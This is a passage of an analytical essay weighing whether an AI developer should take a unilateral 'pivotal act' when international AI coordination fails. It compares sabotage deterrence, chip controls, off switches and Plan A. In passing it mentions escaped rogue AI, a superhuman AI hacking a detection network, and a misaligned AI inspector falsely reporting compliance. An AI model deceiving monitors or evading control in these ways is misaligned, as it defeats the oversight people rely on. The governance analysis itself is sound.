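This affects what the developer will give up. Suppose admitting foreign inspectors would raise the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points but lose the developer 1 unit of value. With the weak fallback, the concession is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the developer should make it. With the strong one, it is worth only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the developer should refuse. Even a developer that cared only about humanity would make the same calculation and put its best people to work on the AI.

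Refusing a concession because the fallback seems better can be rational if the developer has valued the fallback correctly. But a developer that overrates its AI may think a fallback worth 2 is worth 7, and so refuse a concession it should have made. That makes the talks more likely to fail, and if they do, the developer has to rely on the AI it overrated.

Governments could relax their efforts for the same reason. Officials who believe that a competent company will prevent the catastrophe may see less need to push for an unpopular treaty. A developer could counteract its own complacency by committing money and staff to coordination before it knows how good its fallback is, but it can't do much about officials who would rather leave the matter to somebody else.

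### A feared fallback can push others to agree

The plan might also have the opposite effect, making a rival more willing to agree to limits. Suppose the rival values an agreement at 5, carrying on without limits at 6, and being shut down by the developer at 0. Without the threat, the rival refuses. If it thinks refusing would lead to the act with probability *q*, refusing is worth 6(1 − *q*), so agreeing is better once *q* is above one in six.

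Even a fairly doubtful threat might work, as long as agreeing keeps the rival safe. Suppose the threat is quite credible, with *q* at 50 percent, so that refusing is worth 3. If the rival also sees a 50 percent chance that the developer would act after an agreement, agreeing is worth only 2.5, and the rival refuses. It would agree only if it put that chance below 40 percent. Seeming more willing to act doesn't help the developer if it also makes its promise to hold back less believable.

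The threat is therefore credible only if the developer can carry out the act, would really do so, and can tell whether a rival has complied. The developer also has to survive making the threat. In the 2022 discussion, one sceptic noted that states don't generally negotiate under this kind of pressure. A state might respond with a search warrant or a missile, depending on where the developer was. The rival in the example had only two choices, but a real government could also stop the developer before it acts.

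### Deterrence by sabotage

That third choice is central to the best-known account of how states would respond to such a project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. Each state holds back because it expects the others to disable its project. The threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections.

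They have states in mind, but a company's pivotal act would look much the same to a foreign government, because it would give one organisation in one country power over everyone else's AI projects. A follow-up paper, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), argues that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A developer's promise to act only if coordination fails is the same kind of assurance.

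A more basic difficulty for the conditional proposal is that, under MAIM, states sabotage a project once they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. How threatening a project looks depends mainly on what its AI can do, so a developer that kept a suitable AI in reserve until the talks finished would look nearly as threatening as one that planned to use it at once. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors. A developer might well need that research to obtain its AI in time.

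They also see deterrence as a route to cooperation. Wary states won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and the threat of sabotage can push reluctant states to allow inspection. Fear does help produce an agreement here, but it is fear of what states will do to a dangerous project, and the developer is one of the parties under pressure.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that it never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that the uncertainty encourages miscalculation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, so a frightened state might not stop at sabotage.

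Another objection, made in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that the signs states would watch, such as chips and data centres, are an unreliable guide to a rival's progress. A state could then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the American military analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, share the worry about premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their scheme. That is a fair point, but a policy of preparing for sabotage could still make a mistaken attack more likely.

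Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone, since a state that halts its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. This is less of a problem with a developer that sincerely follows the conditional proposal, because it values an agreement and so gains something by halting as part of one. But a developer convinced that the talks have failed and that a rival is about to destroy the world would be very hard to deter, and sabotage might only make it act sooner.

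The analyst David Abecassis argues that fully autonomous research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anybody could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state that wants to prevent the act would have to act before the research begins, when it has weaker evidence. The developer would then need protection from sabotage well before it had the powerful AI.

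### Other responses to a rival's plan

In a forum essay on the "rival AI deployment problem", a hypothetical state has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten coercion.

According to the essay, a major state is unlikely to acquiesce when it sees a threat to its security or status, though states sometimes do, as when the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s. Coercion has a mixed record. Sanctions encouraged Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but the United States later left the deal, and earlier sabotage had only delayed the programme. After each failed measure, a state is also tempted to try a harsher one.

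The essay tentatively favors an agreement that nobody deploys the AI until its developer can prove that it is aligned, and that the major states settle in advance what it may be used for. Medical research would be easy to accept. Preventing global catastrophes would probably be more controversial, because it could involve surveillance and interference with other states' armed forces. If a developer promised to use its AI only to prevent such catastrophes, that might therefore be one of the uses other governments disliked most.

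The essay leaves open whether states could trust one another to keep such an agreement, even if they allowed inspections or built the AI in a joint project. It also assumes that states know how far along their rivals are, but the United States was surprised by how soon the Soviet Union had a nuclear bomb, and in the late 1950s it greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviets had.

### A public plan or a secret one

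If the developer publishes its plan, other governments learn whom to stop and roughly when. The danger that one of them will intervene first grows as the deadline approaches, because a government that expects the act in June has to stop the developer by May. Hostile officials could also cite the published plan as a reason to call any later accident an attack.

Secrecy avoids this for as long as it lasts. But a secret condition cannot reassure a rival or encourage it to agree. It doesn't bind the developer much either, since no outsider can complain when the developer loosens it. The plan may still lead the developer to neglect coordination, as described above, without the benefit of a threat that pushes rivals to agree.

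The secret is also unlikely to last. Suppose 200 people know the plan and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it in a year. The chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With 20 people it is about 82 percent, but 20 people would struggle to prepare such an act, and Critch's point about staff turnover applies to them too. When the plan leaks, rivals may hear that the developer intends to stop them but not hear about the condition. If the developer then announces the condition, rivals will have good reason to think it was invented after the leak.

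A developer could publish the condition for acting and name who will judge whether it has been met, while keeping its AI's exact abilities and any preparations confidential. Outsiders could then hold the developer to the condition without learning when to strike against it. They would still have to guess whether the developer had a suitable AI, and a nervous government might assume that it did. The developer could let a few trusted inspectors see more, at some risk of leaks.

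Strong disapproval of pivotal acts may push people towards secrecy. In a later discussion, one participant objected to treating a large share of possible strategies as villainous, and believed that most people who thought a pivotal act was necessary were already unwilling to say so. Critch's criticism could therefore lead some developers to abandon the idea and others only to stop mentioning it. Another reader complained that Critch's essay would spread the distrust it described.

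### Intending what it would be wrong to do

A developer might try to bring about an agreement by threatening an act that it would be wrong to carry out, for example because its AI was unreliable and could kill millions of people. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a similar case in which a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

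Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate even if retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the natural view that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. If a man intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult, we think badly of him even if the insult never comes. But an intention to retaliate can change what an enemy does, whether or not anybody retaliates. Kavka calls such effects autonomous. If they prevent the attack, there is never an occasion for the wrongful act.

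Kavka's argument holds only in special cases. A bluff must be likely to fail, a real intention must be very likely to work, the threatened harm must not greatly exceed the harm it prevents, and the agent must be unlikely to end up carrying out the threat. A company could meet the first condition, since Kavka notes that groups that decide collectively may find it hard to bluff. It would have much more trouble with the others, because governments might respond with sabotage and the act might be as bad as the catastrophe.

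The nuclear case also differs because an enemy can avoid retaliation by not attacking, whereas no single party can make coordination succeed. If a government accepted every term of a treaty but another country's parliament rejected it, the developer would be threatening the first country's companies even though their government had done everything the developer asked.

Most defenders of the conditional proposal think the act would be right once its conditions held, so they don't face this paradox. But Kavka's point about autonomous effects still applies to them and favours Critch, because if an intention's effects can make it right to intend a wrongful act, they can also make it wrong to intend a rightful one. *Devils Bargains*, a philosophical essay on nuclear deterrence, allows that forming a deterrent intention might be wrong because it is too risky or would damage relations between the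 parties. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, likewise rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is immoral because of the intention it requires, but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against it.

Even if it were right to form the intention, a good developer might be unable to. Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent can't truly intend to do something it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to do. Making a pledge isn't enough, and Kavka says such an agent would have to corrupt itself deliberately. For a company, this might mean promoting people who would give the order regardless, or building an AI that would carry it out without question, and both would still be there after a treaty was signed.

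*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) examines the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out, even when doing so no longer serves the agent's interests. A developer that accepted this argument could make a more convincing threat. But it would have to go ahead with the act even after learning that its AI was less reliable than it had thought, a discovery that should cancel the trigger. If the developer keeps the right to cancel, some rivals will refuse to agree and wait to see whether it cancels.

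## What else could be done after coordination fails

Suppose talks really have failed, and a developer has an AI it can trust and enough time to use it. The developer has then met three of the four conditions. The fourth permits a pivotal act only if nothing less drastic would work. The developer still has to show that every milder measure would fail too, and that the act would turn out better than leaving things alone.

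San Francisco faced a choice of this kind in April 1906, when an earthquake broke the water mains and the city began to burn. Soldiers and firemen dynamited buildings to make firebreaks, and some of the explosions started new fires. Meanwhile, navy crews saved much of the waterfront by pumping water from the bay, so the broken mains alone did not justify using dynamite.

What remains to be tried depends on why coordination failed.

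| Why coordination failed | What might still work |
|---|---|
| Neither side could check that the other was complying | Better inspection, perhaps with the help of AI |
| Too many governments had to agree | A deal among the few that control the most advanced chips |
| Governments did not believe in the danger | Demonstrations, or restraint by the leading country first |
| One rival was determined to go ahead regardless | Pressure or sabotage by governments, and stronger defences |

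Only the last row comes close to a case for force, and even there a government could use it instead of a developer.

### Emergency means in other hands

Critch wants humanity, but not AI developers, to prepare ways of destroying the hardware a runaway AI is using. In 2022 he gave two examples of emergencies that would call for them: an AI that has leaked onto the internet, and an irresponsible country developing AGI unsafely.

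Destroying other people's property is risky enough, and a developer that has its AGI plan or carry out the job adds the risk that the AGI is deceptive or misaligned. This is one of Critch's reasons for excluding developers. An agency that built its emergency tools without AGI would avoid the added risk. Critch also fears that a developer's plan would cause distrust and racing.

A commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which they fear AI and most organisations don't, and that telling them this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. This objection is strong if the talks have just collapsed and nobody else has prepared, but weaker if there are still years to prepare, because governments do get ready for emergencies they think unlikely. The United States,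 for example, keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although the disease was eradicated decades ago.

Giving a government the tools doesn't guarantee that it will get other countries' consent before using them. A country that Critch would call irresponsible is unlikely to consent to the destruction of its hardware, and would regard it as an attack. His distinction works better for an escaped AI, since its owners may want it stopped as much as anyone.

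Another commenter saw a trade-off between technical and political ability. Either an almost omnipotent aligned AI or unlimited political power would be enough on its own, but realistic plans need some of each. So a developer that has lost hope of a treaty but still has one government's support can make do with a weaker AI than a developer with no support, and a weaker AI is easier to align.

### Critch's pivotal process

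In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch illustrates a pivotal process with an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a widely distributed network could physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design or install a part, so no single institution would impose the whole system on the world. Critch doesn't predict that they will succeed, and he asks readers to suppose that the immune system would be enough.

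In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would run the world dictatorship that controlled this network, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen a frightening example of a pivotal act to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder because it was vaguer, and that nobody could tell whether it was milder until Critch filled in the details.

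Others said that nobody yet knows how to detect a rogue AI reliably, so the detector would probably be a complicated program that its makers kept updating, and a superhuman AI might well hack it. A reader who knew about hardware security said that people can build effectively unhackable systems, for example with code that nobody can modify and separate computers that check one another. But this reader couldn't judge the immune system without knowing what it would look for, and asked what would happen if an American system found a rogue AI in China or Russia.

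False alarms would be a problem too. If the network checked 100,000 sites once a day and wrongly flagged a site in one of every million checks, it would shut down a harmless site about 36 times a year. If a real rogue AI appeared once a year, about 97 percent of the shutdowns would be mistakes. People could review each alarm first, but a fast AI might act before they finished.

Yudkowsky is right that a system of control doesn't become harmless because many people built it. The finished network would have the same power over a reluctant country whether one company or forty governments installed it. But he compares only the end results. During a pivotal process, a government can reject a component, put its own officials at the controls or withdraw, which it can't do if it learns of a pivotal act only afterwards. Critch shows that reaching a pivotal result doesn't logically require a single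 actor, but not that his route is feasible, and his example involves coercion he doesn't describe.

The less computing power it takes to train a dangerous AI, the more intrusive the monitoring has to be. As long as it takes a huge data centre, inspectors can concentrate on chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Scott Alexander's blog, compares chip controls to the American rules for drugs such as Xanax. Factories register with the government and accept inspections, while pharmacies have to prove that they are secure and record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. These rules are very far from a world dictatorship, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. But if a university's computers were enough, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and Yudkowsky's description would be closer to the truth.

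A pivotal process is a form of coordination, so a developer can't simply turn to it once coordination has failed. But some parts of it need no agreement. Any company can repair the flaws in its own software, and one country can install shutdown equipment in its own data centres. These steps would make it harder for an escaped AI to spread, though they wouldn't stop a determined rival abroad.

### Agreements among fewer parties

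A small group might still reach an agreement when the whole world can't. If each of ten governments has an independent 80 percent chance of accepting a deal, there is an 11 percent chance that all ten will accept it, but a 64 percent chance that any given pair will. Herd's last-minute moratorium also relies on a small group, since the first people to control a superhuman AI would declare and enforce it. Several leading developers could also pause together and pool their safety research.

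A small group that pauses needs to control enough of the world's chips and talent that outsiders can't catch up. Its members also have to stay in the agreement, because one that secretly leaves gains a lead over the others. For everyone outside the group, its decision is still unilateral. Two governments that forcibly stopped every other country's AI projects would be less likely than one company to have misjudged the situation, but the other countries would have no more say in the decision.

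If an agreement failed because the parties didn't trust one another, limited AI might make it workable. For example, an AI inspector could examine how a company trained a model and tell foreign officials only whether the company had broken the rules, so they would never see confidential details. Because the company would have consented to the inspection, the AI wouldn't have to defeat anyone and could be much weaker than one meant for a pivotal act.

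A misaligned or hacked AI inspector could falsely report that all was well. Using several inspectors from competing companies and countries would be safer, provided they didn't share a flaw. AI inspectors would also give governments powerful new tools for watching people, and they would not help if the talks failed because a government rejected limits altogether.

### Karnofsky's developer and agency

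In 2022 Holden Karnofsky considered what a leading developer should do in circumstances much like the conditional proposal's. His imaginary company, Magma, expects to build transformative AI within a year and thinks nobody else is likely to deploy such a system for at least another six months. He also imagines an agency called IAIA that tracks these projects and could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body created by treaty.

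Before Magma has an AI it can trust, Karnofsky wants it to work on alignment, protect its models from theft and make deals with competitors. A deal could be as small as sharing some information or as large as a merger. A rival that owned part of Magma would have less reason to race against it. IAIA would monitor projects and encourage good practice, and suppliers of computing power might favour the companies it endorsed. Magma and IAIA would both have to be selective about what they shared, because a discovery that helps avoid misalignment can also help a careless company build a more powerful AI.

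Once Magma has a powerful AI it can trust, it tries to keep careful developers ahead of dangerous ones. It deploys safe systems widely, earns money and support from them, and uses them to develop better systems.

Karnofsky considers drastic measures only if coordination looks likely to fail. Governments would then take the lead in suppressing dangerous AI development around the world, by force if necessary, and IAIA would recommend or perhaps authorise this. Magma could also argue for it, and its AI might develop technology to help. In an extreme case, Karnofsky thinks, Magma and IAIA might advocate deploying an AI despite a real risk that it is misaligned, because others were about to deploy something worse. He wants a high bar for that decision, since people in that position may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

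So Karnofsky's developer can be as pessimistic about its rivals as any supporter of the conditional proposal and still not use force itself. But this depends heavily on IAIA, whose power comes mainly from governments' respect for its advice. No such agency exists, and governments that had just rejected a treaty might ignore one. Karnofsky also assumes that Magma and IAIA both mean well and recognise this in each other. He warns that a badly handled approach to a government might lead it to rush out its own most advanced AI before its rivals did. The measures he recommends for the earlier stage are more robust, because a company can take most of them whatever governments think.

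In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a more modest plan for a lone developer. A company without political support uses its few months' lead to reduce the danger from its own AI, and then hands over to its AIs. It needs no agency or agreement for this, but its rivals carry on because it doesn't try to stop them. If one of them would destroy the world six months later regardless, a safe AI helps only if it finds some protection in the meantime. The developer has then left the AI to decide what to do about rivals, which may be the hardest part.

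### An off switch for AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures and rates how dangerous each would be. Barnett and Scher belong to MIRI's technical governance team, and the ratings represent that team's opinion rather than MIRI's as a whole.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
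| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Of the four futures, the national project is the closest to a pivotal act. The US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. The project receives three high ratings, and Barnett and Scher call it and the two futures below it in the table reckless.

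These ratings describe how dangerous each future would be, but not how easy it would be to reach. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and that there isn't enough political will for one. They want an off switch first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide if governments ever decide to. It could have several levels, and a first version might cover only the United States. Governments that don't fear misaligned AI might still want it as protection against terrorists.

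They cite the treaties on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as partial precedents. But they accept that banned technologies have often had only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before its development needs to stop.

If the world doesn't build an off switch in time, Barnett and Scher consider other ways to reach a halt. A national project could abandon the race after recognizing the danger. States that threatened to sabotage one another might need so much inspection that they ended up with something close to an off switch. A near-disaster might change governments' minds, if humanity survived it. The United States could also halt by itself and use its lead to negotiate, and the sacrifice would show other countries that it took the danger seriously. Barnett and Scher don't expect a purely American halt to last, because other countries would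 eventually catch up.

This is good advice for anyone who still has time, but it is less help to a developer who correctly believes that a rival will cause a catastrophe next month, because all these routes depend on a government changing course. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that humanity loses if somebody presses the switch too late. They are also pessimistic about relying on better defences, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

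### Plan A and what happens if it breaks down

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, with five other named authors. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the planners think the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

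Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. They report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they wouldn't have a real vote. So from the point of view of most countries, the best-known plan for coordination is two states acting together. It would be far more open than a company's secret operation and would offer everybody something, but a government in Brasília or Delhi might still feel that others had decided its future.

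The planners give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. On these figures, the world has at most a 17 percent chance of getting the deal and avoiding catastrophe, and at least an 80 percent chance of having to manage without the deal.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes four alternatives to Plan A, and in none of them does a company forcibly stop everyone else. In a discussion of the plan, a member of the AI Futures Project said that one alternative, a complete shutdown, might even be better than Plan A. The planners' main worry is that a shutdown wouldn't last. *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, reports their argument that treaties eventually break down, as the American and Russian nuclear arms treaties did after about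 thirty years. They would rather build superintelligence under good conditions than risk a chaotic race later.

Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down AI development. If he is right, one failed agreement could lead to a stricter one. A developer that responded to the first failure with a drastic unilateral act would be acting just when governments had learned why they needed to go further.

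The planners have also considered how to limit the damage if the deal collapses. Computing power would keep growing under the agreement, so a new race would go faster than the one the deal had interrupted. Tom Davidson, who studied AI-enabled coups, calls this extra computing power "dry tinder". The planners therefore want data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return both countries to roughly where they started. As in the conditional proposal, failed coordination would trigger a drastic measure, but the countries affected would have agreed to it in advance, and no single party would gain control over the rest.

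Somebody would still have to decide whether the deal had broken down. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it contains no decision procedures. A government that wrongly suspected cheating might destroy expensive data centres and provoke a war. The planners' suggestions for further work on *Plan A* include a version that limits computing power from the start, so that there would be less to destroy. A contributor to the project thinks that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

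Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. For example, it could require them to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20 percent for research. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If so, Gan's model underestimates the benefit of a pause by the leader, because it assumes the follower continues at full speed.

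Regulating American companies doesn't require any foreign government to agree, so it remains possible after international talks fail. It does require the US government to act, and it would slow China less if Chinese companies came to rely less on American research. A single developer could have a similar but smaller effect by slowing its own work or publishing less about how to make AI more capable.

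### If coordination had not really failed

Whoever declares that coordination has failed may be wrong. The table compares the effects of each option if that judgment is wrong and if it is right.

| Option | If coordination could still have succeeded | If coordination had really failed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's pivotal act | Ends the talks and imposes a lasting result that nobody needed | May prevent a catastrophe if the AI is reliable |
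| Sabotage by a government | Probably wrecks the agreement and risks war | Delays the rival |
| A deal among a few states | Can expand, unless those left out resent it | Works if the members control enough chips |
| Limits in the leading country | Makes a wider agreement easier | Buy time while rivals depend on its research |
| An off switch that begins in one country | Becomes part of the wider agreement | Protects only where it has been built |
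| Emergency tools held by governments | Help to enforce the agreement, unless rivals see them as weapons | May stop an escaped AI |
| Safety research shared with careful rivals | Remains useful | Makes rivals safer but does not stop them |

The last four options would mostly still be useful if the judgment that coordination had failed turned out to be wrong. Plan A is also somewhat robust. Greenblatt argues that even a partial or badly implemented version would help, because verification and openness about research do a lot of good on their own. The milder measures also leave the developer free to act later, although it may wait too long.

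If the judgment that coordination has failed is correct, milder measures may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they lead to a good outcome 90 percent of the time if coordination can still succeed, but only 25 percent of the time if it can't. The pivotal act turns out well 50 percent of the time in either case. The developer should then carry out the pivotal act only if it is more than about 62 percent sure that coordination has failed.

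If better preparation raised the milder measures' chance of working after a real failure from 25 to 40 percent, the developer would have to be more than 80 percent sure that coordination had failed for the act to be the better choice. If it raised their chance to 50 percent, the act would not be the better choice even if the developer were certain.
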